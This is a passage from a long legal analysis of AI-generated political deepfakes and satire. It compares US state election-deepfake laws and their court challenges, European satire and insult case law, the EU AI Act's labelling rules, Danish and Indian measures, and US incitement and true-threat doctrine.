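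California argued that its law did not cover satire, because satire does not purport to be an authentic record. Judge Mendez disagreed, noting that ordinary people had taken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real. The state itself had earlier told him that a voter might believe the Harris advertisement. He also found that the required notice did not make the law acceptable, because forcing satirists to add it would "kill the joke". His injunction protects only the people and companies that sued, although his reasoning would apply to anyone.

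AB 2655 would have required the largest platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates that users reported near an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). It exempted satire and parody without requiring a notice, but platforms would have had to judge which posts qualified. X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, joined the challenge. Mendez ruled against the law in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. He did not decide whether it violated free speech.

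California appealed on September 19, 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account of the AB 2655 appeal lists no decision from the appeals court.

### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force. The 2023 statute makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent if the person spreading it knows or should know that it is one. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, quotes the text. The ban originally covered the 90 days before an election, but according to FindLaw it now covers the 90 days around a party's nominating convention and the voting period before an election. Prosecutors must also show an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The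 statute has no exception for satire, so its only protection for satirists is the requirement that the fake be realistic.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. The judge excluded the state's expert declaration after concluding that the expert had undermined his credibility by using AI to help write it, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The judge still declined to block the law, and three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision on February 9, 2026, in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026). Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for urgent relief, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

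The judges also ruled that Kohls had no standing to sue, meaning he faced no injury a court could remedy. They reasoned that the law did not cover his video because its title included the word "parody". In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the title does not appear in the video itself and that under the statute only the video's realism matters. The objection is good because, on the court's reading, one person could make the senator's picture lawful by titling it "parody", and the next could make it criminal by reposting the same file without the title. The court denied the petition.

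X filed its own challenge in 2025. The judge paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let it pursue an argument based on Section 230, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On December 2, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for that argument as well, because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with the intent to affect an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as saying that X's lawyer "admitted as much". X has since amended its complaint. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Kohls case is on hold for possible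 coordination with X's. Neither suit has yet produced a ruling on whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 banned the reckless distribution of realistic fake advertisements that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators refused to exempt parody and satire (The Washington Times, 2026). A satirist could comply by keeping a disclaimer on screen for the whole video, in letters as large as any other text, and by citing the original footage.

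The Babylon Bee sued over Hawaii's Act 191, and on January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of her reasoning. Defamation and fraud usually require actual harm, but Act 191 required only a risk of it, which she found both too broad and too vague. She also thought rebuttals and voter education could serve the state's purpose while restricting less speech. The state conceded that much of what it had banned was already unprotected defamation, which helped persuade her that the new law was unnecessary. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, welcomed the result in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) as a victory for satiric commentary.

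Mendez and Park both trusted corrections a good deal. The plaintiffs' experts had shown them evidence that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces the spread of false posts. But reducing a post's spread is different from repairing a reputation, which the fact-check in the Pelosi and Buma experiment failed to do. This doesn't make the rulings wrong, because under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that milder measures would fail, and neither state did. Still, a politician who answers a fake with more speech should not expect to undo all the damage.

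In the most recent ruling, a judge found that a 2025 Montana law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content is likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three candidates complained to the state's election regulator. The day before the court hearing, the regulator conceded that the flyers were protected satire, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*.

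On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters nevertheless barred Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarises her reasons, which resemble those of Mendez. The order is preliminary and protects nobody else, but it allowed the committee to run its planned advertisements in that autumn's legislative races (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

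Other states have their own versions. Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer who advises on election rules, wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules and no consensus among the states.

### What the senator can still sue over

None of these rulings gives anyone a constitutional right to pass off an invented crime as real. Mendez and Park both named defamation law as one of the tools states already have. The senator's strongest case would involve a picture that looks like a photograph, shows something people could believe he did, carries no sign of being a joke, and comes from someone who knew viewers would believe it.

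Proving that knowledge would be the difficult part, though the generator may have made it easier. Newspaper editors rarely write down that they hope to mislead readers, but a user who asks a model for grainy footage "so it looks real", then crops out the watermark and posts the file as news, has left a record that the senator's lawyers can demand. A prompt containing only the senator's name and the word "shooting" would give them almost no evidence.

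The suit would still be slow. The senator first has to identify an anonymous poster, and the election will be long over by the time a jury hears the case. If he sued the provider instead, Section 230 might not protect it, because the law covers content that somebody else supplies, and a picture made by the company's own model does not clearly qualify. But he would also have to prove actual malice, and quite possibly nobody at the company saw the picture before the user posted it.

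## Parody and satire in European and other law

Politicians have more legal grounds to challenge fake images of themselves in Europe than in the United States. American courts mainly ask whether viewers could take the picture as fact. European courts ask that too, but they also weigh the maker's freedom of expression against the subject's reputation and dignity, so a politician can sometimes win against a picture that deceived nobody. Since August 2026 the European Union has also required labels on many deepfakes. Several American judges have blocked similar requirements.

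### Satire before the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, a wider body than the EU, have respected the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression but lets a state restrict it where necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect someone's reputation. In satire cases, a satirist who has lost in the national courts usually brings the case, against the state rather than the politician. The judges then review how the national courts weighed freedom of expression against the reason for restricting it.

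The leading judgment is *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). The applicant, a Viennese artists' association, exhibited Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse* in 1998. The painting showed public figures in sexual positions, with painted naked bodies and faces taken from newspaper photographs. One was Walter Meischberger, a former general secretary of Austria's far-right Freedom Party. He sued, and an Austrian appeal court ordered the association to stop exhibiting the painting and pay him damages.

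The European Court of Human Rights found, by four votes to three, that Austria had violated Article 10. The majority said courts must examine any interference with satire carefully, because satire is a form of art and social commentary that exaggerates and distorts reality and so "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". They thought nobody could take the painting as an account of Meischberger's private life, and that it concerned his standing as a politician, a role in which he had to tolerate more criticism than a private citizen. They also noted that the Austrian order had no limit in time or place. Two of the dissenting judges agreed that the painting did not portray reality and could be read as caricature, but thought it violated the dignity of the people in it.

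Anyone with an image generator can now make this sort of montage in seconds, placing a real face in an implausible scene. The majority's reasoning gives that person a strong defence, but the result would have been the opposite if one judge had voted differently.

*Case of Eon v. France* (2013) concerned a small placard that Hervé Eon, a socialist activist, waved at President Nicolas Sarkozy in 2008. It read "Casse toi pov'con" ("Get lost, you sad prick"). Sarkozy had said the same thing to a farmer who refused to shake his hand, and it had become a slogan at demonstrations (Council of Europe, *Eon v. France*). French courts convicted Eon of insulting the president and gave him a suspended fine of 30 euros. The Strasbourg judges found a violation of his freedom of expression even though he had paid nothing. They saw the placard as political criticism in the form of satirical impertinence,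 and thought that criminal penalties for such conduct would discourage others from using satire in public debate. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights: Eon v. France*, reads the judgment as a warning against overprotecting presidents. France abolished the offence later that year.

The Court reasoned similarly in 2021 when it ruled for Michael Dickinson, an artist whom Turkey had prosecuted for a collage that put Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's head on a dog's body.

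In *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (2022), Portuguese courts had fined a political opponent of a town's leadership for aggravated defamation after he posted three cartoons by another artist on his blog. The cartoons mocked the local councillors and sexualised the mayor's "right-hand woman", Ms E.G. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Portuguese courts had taken the cartoons out of context, paying too little attention to the political dispute behind them and to what the blogger meant to say. It considered their exaggeration and provocation normal for satire. The decision was unanimous, although Voorhoof (2022) describes the case as on the border between political satire and sexist hate speech.

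All four judgments protect makers whose audience could see the exaggeration. None involved a picture that someone might mistake for a record of an event, so they give little help to the maker of a believable fake. The Court has long distinguished factual claims, which a speaker may have to support, from opinions, which nobody can prove. A photorealistic picture of the shooting would probably count as a factual claim, as in the United States.

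Crude abuse can also lose protection without deceiving anyone. In *Miladze v. Georgia*, the Court accepted a fine for a man whose viral TikTok video attacked officials over transport policy in Tbilisi. It stressed that the insults were aggressive and sexually explicit and that the platform had a wide reach, according to Brussels Signal's *European Court of Human Rights rules vulgar online insults...* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with *Eon*, which also involved a vulgar insult in a political dispute. The best distinction is probably that Eon was repeating the president's own words to him, so his vulgarity made a point. Satire that celebrates terrorism, like the cartoon in *Leroy v. France*, is another exception and belongs with the law on incitement.

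### Parody in EU copyright law

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, defined parody in *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014). Johan Deckmyn, a politician from the Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang, had handed out calendars whose cover imitated an old *Suske en Wiske* comic book. The original cover shows a character scattering coins to a crowd. The calendar replaced that character with the mayor of Ghent and showed the people gathering the coins wearing veils or with dark skin. The comic artist's heirs sued for copyright infringement.

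The Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must be an expression of humour or mockery (Reed Smith, 2014). It doesn't have to mock the work it borrows from, so a comic book cover can be used to attack a mayor. Judges must balance the parodist's freedom against the rights holders' interests, and the heirs had a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with a discriminatory message.

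Strowel (2014), in *'Parody' becomes a concept of EU law*, points out that *Deckmyn* defines parody only for copyright. The mayor was not a party, and nobody asked the judges whether the calendar had damaged his reputation. If a user prompts for a politician as the killer in a well-known film poster, *Deckmyn* helps decide whether the film studio can object, but the politician has to rely on national law. A photorealistic shooting that borrows from no existing work isn't a parody in the *Deckmyn* sense, even if its maker finds it funny.

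### Insult and dignity in Germany

German law can protect a politician even from ridicule that nobody believes. In 1987, a year before *Hustler v. Falwell*, the Federal Constitutional Court let stand a cartoonist's conviction for drawing Franz Josef Strauß, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with a pig in judge's robes. The judges accepted that the drawings were art but found that they attacked Strauß's human dignity, which the German constitution does not allow to be balanced against other rights.

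The best-known recent dispute began in March 2016, when the comedian Jan Böhmermann read a poem about Erdoğan on a public television channel. He introduced it as an example of abuse that free speech does not cover. The poem mixed references to Erdoğan's repression of minorities with claims that he had sex with animals. Erdoğan demanded a prosecution under section 103 of the Criminal Code, an old offence of insulting foreign heads of state, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government gave the permission the law required. Prosecutors dropped the case that October because the poem's absurdity made it hard to prove that Böhmermann meant it as a serious insult. Parliament then repealed the offence, with effect from January 2018.

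Erdoğan did better in the civil courts, which didn't have to find criminal intent. In 2017 a Hamburg court barred Böhmermann from repeating 18 of the poem's 24 lines. It allowed the lines that criticised Erdoğan's politics and banned those it considered purely degrading. An appeal court agreed in 2018, the Federal Court of Justice refused a further appeal in 2019, and the Constitutional Court declined to take up Böhmermann's complaint in 2022, so the ban remains. An American court following *Hustler* would have had to reject Erdoğan's claim, because no reasonable listener would have taken the poem's insults as statements of fact.

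A picture usually shows one scene, so a judge can't assess it line by line like a poem. German courts deal with this by separating the message of a satirical work from its exaggerated form and testing each. If an AI video shows an interior minister clubbing migrants, the message may be that his border policy is brutal, and the clubbing is the exaggeration. This method works best when viewers can recognise the exaggeration, which is harder when the video looks like news footage.

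Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on an altered photograph in 2005. A business magazine had shown Ron Sommer, then head of Deutsche Telekom, sitting on a crumbling letter T. The editors had put his head on another man's body and slightly stretched his face in the process. Viewers could see that the scene was a joke, but not that his face had been altered. The judges held that viewers take a photograph to show what a person really looks like, so a hidden alteration conveys something false, even when the surrounding picture is satire and the alteration isn't malicious. Applied to AI-generated images, this principle would mean that a maker can rely on the absurdity of a scene only for the parts that viewers recognise as invented.

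Section 188 of the German Criminal Code has long punished defamation of people in political life more severely than ordinary defamation. Since April 2021 it has also covered insults, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The insult must be public, relate to the person's position in public life, and be capable of making their public work considerably more difficult. Local councillors have the same protection as ministers. Parliament extended the section largely because of threats and abuse against local politicians. The far-right party AfD and other critics argue that it shields the powerful.

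In April 2025 a court in Bamberg convicted David Bendels, the editor of a newspaper close to the AfD, under section 188 for posting a doctored photograph of Nancy Faeser, then interior minister. It showed her holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of speech"; the sign in the original photograph commemorated the Holocaust. The court treated the picture as a false factual claim that viewers could not easily recognise as altered, and gave Bendels a suspended prison sentence of seven months. He appealed, so the case is better evidence of one trial court's reasoning than of what German law requires. The punishment was striking, since many people would take the caption as a joke about the minister's record. A fake image of Faeser shooting someone would be a far graver accusation.

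### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for disclosing that a picture is artificial, whatever the picture shows. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, so that software can detect that the content is artificial. Deployers, roughly professional users, must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. A hidden watermark satisfies only the provider's duty, because viewers can't see it.

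Both duties now apply in full. Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, and the amending law that postponed other parts of the Act did not change that date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* (2026) explains that the only concession gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking outputs. Deepfakes made before August 2 don't need labels. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Act also applies to American companies whose outputs are used in the EU.

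The Act leaves a large gap on the user's side because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this exemption to a private person who posts deepfakes on social media, although an earlier draft had excluded deepfakes that someone makes public. The final version therefore leaves out the people who probably make most of these images, while a party's press office, a news site or an influencer who earns money from posting has to comply. The position of an unpaid activist who posts for a campaign is less clear, since the exemption covers only use that is personal as well as unpaid.

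The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads this as excluding physically impossible scenes that have no potential to mislead, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. It also gives a cartoon version of a picture of a historical event as an example of excluded content. On that reading, Gosar's anime clip would need no label.

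The Commission tells deployers to think about everyone likely to see the content, including children, old people and others with little experience of AI. Content that would fool that part of the audience can require a label. This is close to the opposite of the American approach in *Novak*, where the judges refused to measure parody by the most gullible reader on Facebook. The maker's intention doesn't matter, so someone who never meant to fool anyone can still owe a label. But a label is a much lighter burden than a defamation judgment.

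If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The ordinary disclosure rule applies if viewers might be unsure whether something is satire, and a work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative. Deployers should consider whether the style is typical of satire, where the work appears and what the audience expects there.

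One of the Commission's examples is an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise his policies humorously. One of its counterexamples is an AI image of celebrities that falsely implies they did something and has no satirical or fictional purpose. A picture of a politician shooting a protester could fall under either. A plain photorealistic version with no caption looks more like the counterexample, because viewers can't tell from it which policy it mocks.

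The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The code, *Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), calls for ordinary deepfakes to carry an icon with the letters "AI" on the picture itself, for example in the top right corner, or an overlay that looks the same to viewers. For satire, the icon may sit beside the frame, where viewers notice it without clicking. Film-makers can put it in the credits, and galleries can print it on entrance tickets.

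This partly answers Judge Mendez's objection that California's compulsory notice would "kill the joke", because a small icon next to a picture interferes much less than text that fills the screen. But a label outside the frame disappears when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, as happened with the labelled video of Putin. The code only encourages its signatories to work with platforms to preserve labels. The satirical fakes with the least obtrusive labels will therefore be the easiest to pass off as real later. The provider's hidden mark may survive, but it helps only people who think to check for it.

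### Denmark and India

Denmark's government introduced a bill on October 8, 2026 that would prohibit sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval at that point, The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier draft had aimed to take effect in July 2026. Someone once turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

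The main practical effect would be on platforms. Olson (2026), in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, presents the copyright-based right as a way for individuals to get content taken down under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content. The person imitated would only have to show that the imitation is lifelike and that he never agreed to it, without having to prove that it damaged his reputation or that the poster knew it was false.

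The earlier draft exempted imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of power, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests (IP Helpdesk, 2026). According to the Danish culture ministry's notes, discussed in Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, a caricature's content and context can bring it back under the ban. This line seems sensible, but it leaves a difficult judgement to whoever receives the complaint. A platform that has to decide quickly whether a fake of a minister with a gun is "mainly" satire has good reason to remove it, because the minister can take the matter further and the satirist may not bother.

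India puts most of its duties on intermediaries, which include platforms and many AI tools. Amendments to its internet rules took effect on February 20, 2026, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). They cover "synthetically generated information", which means artificial images, audio or video that look real. Intermediaries must label this content, attach permanent metadata to it, and remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or the government flagging it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The previous limit was 36 hours. Tools that generate content must also try to block some kinds altogether, including pictures that falsely show what a person did in a way likely to deceive.

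The amendments exempt routine editing and similar good-faith uses but, unlike the EU and Danish texts, do not exempt satire. An Indian satirist therefore depends on the picture not looking real, or on officials deciding not to flag it. Three hours is also too short for a platform to examine a joke's context properly, and a government that can order removals may be the target of the joke.

### The senator's picture outside the United States

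A politician could more easily take legal action in much of Europe than in America over a photorealistic, uncaptioned picture of him shooting a protester. In Germany he could seek a court order against anyone who spread it, even people who believed it was real, because an order to stop doesn't depend on fault. In America, the actual malice rule would protect most of those people. If the picture's creator appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, he would have trouble defending it as exaggeration because nothing in it looks exaggerated. If the politician knew who had posted the picture, he could also ask German prosecutors to consider section 188.

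Under Article 50, a private user who made the picture would not have to label it, and only the provider's hidden mark would show that it was artificial. A rival party's staff would have to label it visibly from the start. If they didn't, the politician could complain to the national authority, but a fine for a missing label would not compensate him, and a correct label would not make a defamatory picture lawful.

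If the same picture appeared in a satirical magazine, with a headline about the senator's vote on a policing bill, readers would expect satire. The lighter EU label would probably be enough, and an American court would probably find no factual claim. Publishing it in Germany would be riskier if the picture included details that readers could take as real, as they could with Sommer's altered face. A drawing of the same scene would be safe in most of these places. The laws differ most clearly when the drawing also humiliates the politician sexually. *Hustler* protects such a drawing in the United States, the Strasbourg court protected Mühl's painting by one vote, and a German court might well ban it.

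If the protester is a real person, she would gain the most from the Danish bill, although she has almost no claim under American defamation law. The right covers anyone whose likeness is imitated, so she could demand the removal of a lifelike picture of herself being shot, and she would not have to show that it made her look bad. The poster could still argue that the picture was mainly satire about the senator, and the platform would have to decide whether that justified using her face.

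## Incitement and threats in United States law

If the protester in the fabricated image of the senator firing a gun fears that someone might copy the scene, she has to rely on the law of incitement and true threats rather than defamation. The First Amendment protects neither incitement nor true threats, but the Supreme Court has defined both narrowly, often in cases about angry political speech.

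### What counts as incitement

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to film a rally on a farm. Surrounded by hooded men, some of them armed, he said that if the government kept suppressing white people there might have to be "some revengeance taken". An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action".

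Prosecutors therefore have to prove three things. The speaker must have intended to cause a crime; it isn't enough that he should have foreseen one. The crime must be imminent, a term the Court has never defined in hours or days. It must also be likely, which depends on who is listening and what they are ready to do. Speech that fails any of these tests is abstract advocacy, which the state may not punish, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University explains. Brandenburg himself had said only that revenge "might" become necessary.

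In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court reversed Gregory Hess's conviction for disorderly conduct. While sheriff's deputies were clearing antiwar demonstrators off a street in Bloomington, Hess, standing at the side, had said loudly that the demonstrators would take the street "later" or "again". The Court reasoned mainly that he had at worst advocated illegal action at "some indefinite future time". It also found that he wasn't urging anyone to act, because he wasn't speaking to any particular person or group.

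In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi. The civil rights leader Charles Evers had warned a crowd that "we're gonna break your damn neck" if they went into the "racist stores". The shopkeepers sued, and the state courts ordered the boycott's organisers to pay for the lost business. Some people who ignored the boycott had suffered violence, including shots fired at a house. But the recorded incidents came weeks or months after an earlier speech by Evers, and the trial judge had found none after the speech containing the threat. The Supreme Court threw out the award, though it added that Evers's liability would have been a substantial question if violence had followed his words.

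The rule can protect a speaker even when his listeners do act. Days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, an Islamic lecturer in Virginia, urged a group of young men to go abroad and fight. Several of them travelled to a camp in Pakistan run by the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. A jury convicted him in 2005, and he received a life sentence. In January 2026 a federal appeals court threw out his remaining convictions in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026). The judges found his urging too "vague and general" to meet *Brandenburg* (Bernard, *US appeals court reverses convictions of man who promoted jihad after 9/11*), because he had named three countries the men might fight and had not told them where in Pakistan to go or which camp to join. "Plenty of speech encouraging criminal activity is protected," Judge James Wynn wrote (Washington Examiner, *Court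 throws out convictions of Muslim man*).

Speech comes much closer to incitement when an angry crowd is present and the target is nearby. *Thompson v. Trump* (2022) concerned suits by members of Congress and police officers over the storming of the Capitol. Judge Amit Mehta refused to dismiss the claims against Trump because he thought it plausible that telling that crowd to "fight like hell" and march to the Capitol was incitement. He did not decide whether Trump had incited anyone.

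### What counts as a true threat

Federal law makes it a crime to threaten to kill, kidnap or injure the president, punishable by up to five years in prison. Other statutes cover threats against members of Congress and threats against anyone sent across state lines, which include nearly all threats made online.

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the federal statute against threatening the president covers only true threats, not "political hyperbole". At a rally in Washington in 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts said that he had been called for a draft physical and was not going. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, the first man he wanted in his sights was L.B.J., meaning President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the statute but reversed the conviction, because Watts was speaking at a political debate, his listeners laughed,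 and the remark depended on his induction into the army, which he had vowed would never happen.

Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the result, drew on English history. *Def memo re disputed First Amendment instruction* (2025), a defence brief in a recent prosecution, recounts that before the American Revolution it was a crime in Britain to "compass or imagine" the king's death. An AI picture of a president's murder depicts an imagined death, but the American statute also requires a threat.

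Calvert (2023) notes in *Counterman v. Colorado* that exceptions to free speech typically evolve over decades, and the Court defined a true threat more fully in later cases. *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning, described a true threat as a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker does not have to intend to carry out the threat, because the fear it causes is part of the harm.

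For twenty years after that, courts disagreed about what the speaker had to know. Billy Counterman had sent a Colorado singer hundreds of Facebook messages that she never answered. Some implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. Howe, in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, recounts that a court sentenced him to four and a half years for stalking. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that prosecutors must also show that the speaker had some understanding of how his words would come across. Kagan (2023), in *Counterman v. Colorado*, wrote that recklessness is enough, meaning that the speaker is aware of a substantial risk that others will take his words as a threat of violence and says them anyway. According to the UNC School of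 Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the requirement makes some threats harder to prosecute but deters fewer people from lawful speech.

The standard for incitement is stricter than for threats, since the speaker has to want the crime to happen. Justice Kagan explained the difference by noting that incitement is close to ordinary political advocacy. A man who sends a congresswoman a realistic AI video of her murder, and later says it was a joke, can still be guilty of making a threat if he knew there was a serious chance that she would believe he meant it. Particular statutes may require more than this constitutional minimum. The one protecting the president covers only threats made "knowingly and willfully".

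### Kathy Griffin and James Comey

On May 30, 2017, the comedian Kathy Griffin released a photograph of herself holding up a prop that looked like Donald Trump's severed, bloody head. She apologised the same day, and CNN dropped her from its New Year's Eve broadcast. The Secret Service, which protects the president, investigated the incident and interviewed her. That July she announced that the agency had closed the case, and prosecutors never charged her.

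This result seems right under both tests. The photograph contained no call to action. It was grisly, but a comedian posing with a stage prop for a well-known photographer gives little reason to think she is planning a beheading.

On May 15, 2025, James Comey, whom Trump fired as FBI director in 2017, posted a photograph of seashells on a North Carolina beach arranged to read "86 47". The caption was "Cool shell formation on my beach walk". In restaurant slang, to "86" something is to get rid of it, and Trump is the 47th president. Trump said that Comey was calling for his assassination. Comey deleted the post within hours, wrote that he had not known of any violent meaning, and spoke to Secret Service agents that night and the next day.

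On April 28, 2026, a grand jury charged Comey with threatening the president and with sending a threat across state lines. He had already faced a separate federal prosecution, which a court dismissed, according to CBS News' *Comey indicted again on charges stemming from Instagram post*.

In July, his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the new charges. *James B. Comey Jr.'s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026) collects evidence that the slogan is ordinary political language. Online shops have sold "86" merchandise aimed at each of the last four presidencies, and Matt Gaetz, then a Republican congressman, wrote in 2024 that "We've now 86'd" three leaders of his own party, who had merely lost or were giving up their posts. The lawyers add that most dictionaries don't list "kill" as a meaning of "86".

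The defense lawyers' other argument matters more for AI images. They say that even if viewers read the post as a veiled call for someone to kill Trump, it would not be a true threat, because a true threat conveys that the speaker himself will commit the violence. A call for others to commit violence has to meet the test for incitement, which the indictment does not charge. If the judge accepts this argument, many images that seem to cheer on an attack will be hard to prosecute as threats, because they don't indicate what the person posting them will do.

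The prosecutors answered that an objective viewer could read the post to mean "Kill President Trump", and pointed to the plots and attempts against Trump's life in the months before and after it, according to PBS's *No serious dispute that Comey's seashell post could be read*. The usual standard is whether a reasonable person familiar with the context would take the words as a threat, not whether one could. Showing that a viewer could read the post that way may be enough to get the case to a jury, but it's thin support for a conviction. It also isn't obvious that Comey saw the risk, as *Counterman* requires. The prosecutors' own filing describes a text his wife sent him two minutes before the post, defining "86" as "to get rid of or refuse service". Parloff (2026), in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*, reports that the FBI searched for proof that gangsters used the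 term to mean "kill" and that Comey knew this, and that an expert called the theory "preposterous".

Judge Louise Flanagan postponed Comey's arraignment from September 30 to January at the defence's request, which moved the trial to February 2027 (Weston, 2026, *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed*). In late October, with motions still pending, Roberts and two co-authors called the prosecution comical but thought it might well go to trial (2026, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*).

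It's hard to find a legal reason why Comey's seashells led to two felony charges and Griffin's more violent picture of a severed head led to none. The outcomes probably differed because different officials were deciding, and because Trump had publicly pressed his attorney general to prosecute Comey. A provider that bases its rules on what American prosecutors pursue would therefore have a poor guide to what the law forbids.

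### Applying both tests to the senator

The photorealistic picture of the senator shooting a protester isn't incitement on its own, because it doesn't clearly advocate anything. Viewers might take it as an accusation, a joke or a tribute, and only a tribute resembles advocacy. Even a tribute doesn't call for a crime at any particular time, and strangers scrolling through a feed aren't about to act together. For the same reasons, a drawing of the scene isn't incitement, and neither is Trump's jet video.

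*Brandenburg* is an especially poor fit for one of the more plausible dangers, that people will believe a fake and take revenge. Someone who posts a fake image of a senator committing violence as news may enrage a viewer enough to attack the senator, without asking anyone to do so. To convict him of incitement, prosecutors would have to show that he meant the post to cause an attack, and that the attack was likely and imminent.

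A caption can supply the elements of incitement that the picture lacks. Suppose a rally will start outside the senator's office at six. At half past five, somebody sends the picture to a group chat of armed men who are already on their way, with the address, a photograph of one organiser and the words "finish the job tonight". The message calls for a crime, which is imminent because the rally is half an hour away and likely because the men are armed and already travelling there. A jury could reasonably convict the sender, although the picture would be the least important part of the evidence.

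The same message posted three weeks earlier would probably not be incitement because, as in Hess, the violence would not be imminent. It might still be solicitation, the crime of asking somebody to commit a particular offence, which does not have to be imminent. Naming the target matters a great deal. Al-Timimi's solicitation conviction was overturned because he had encouraged unlawful acts in general rather than a specific one, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. A post that offers money for the death of a named official, as the TikTok post about Pam Bondi appeared to do, is much more specific.

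Whether an image is a true threat depends partly on whether the person posting it is also the attacker in the scene. If a stranger posts the picture of the senator with a gun, it is difficult to read it as the stranger's promise to commit violence. Gosar published a clip of himself killing a named colleague, which makes it the closest of the well-known examples to a threat. Prosecutors never charged him, and a court would probably have treated the clip as hyperbole, like Watts's remark, because it was an obvious fantasy in a borrowed cartoon style, addressed to his followers.

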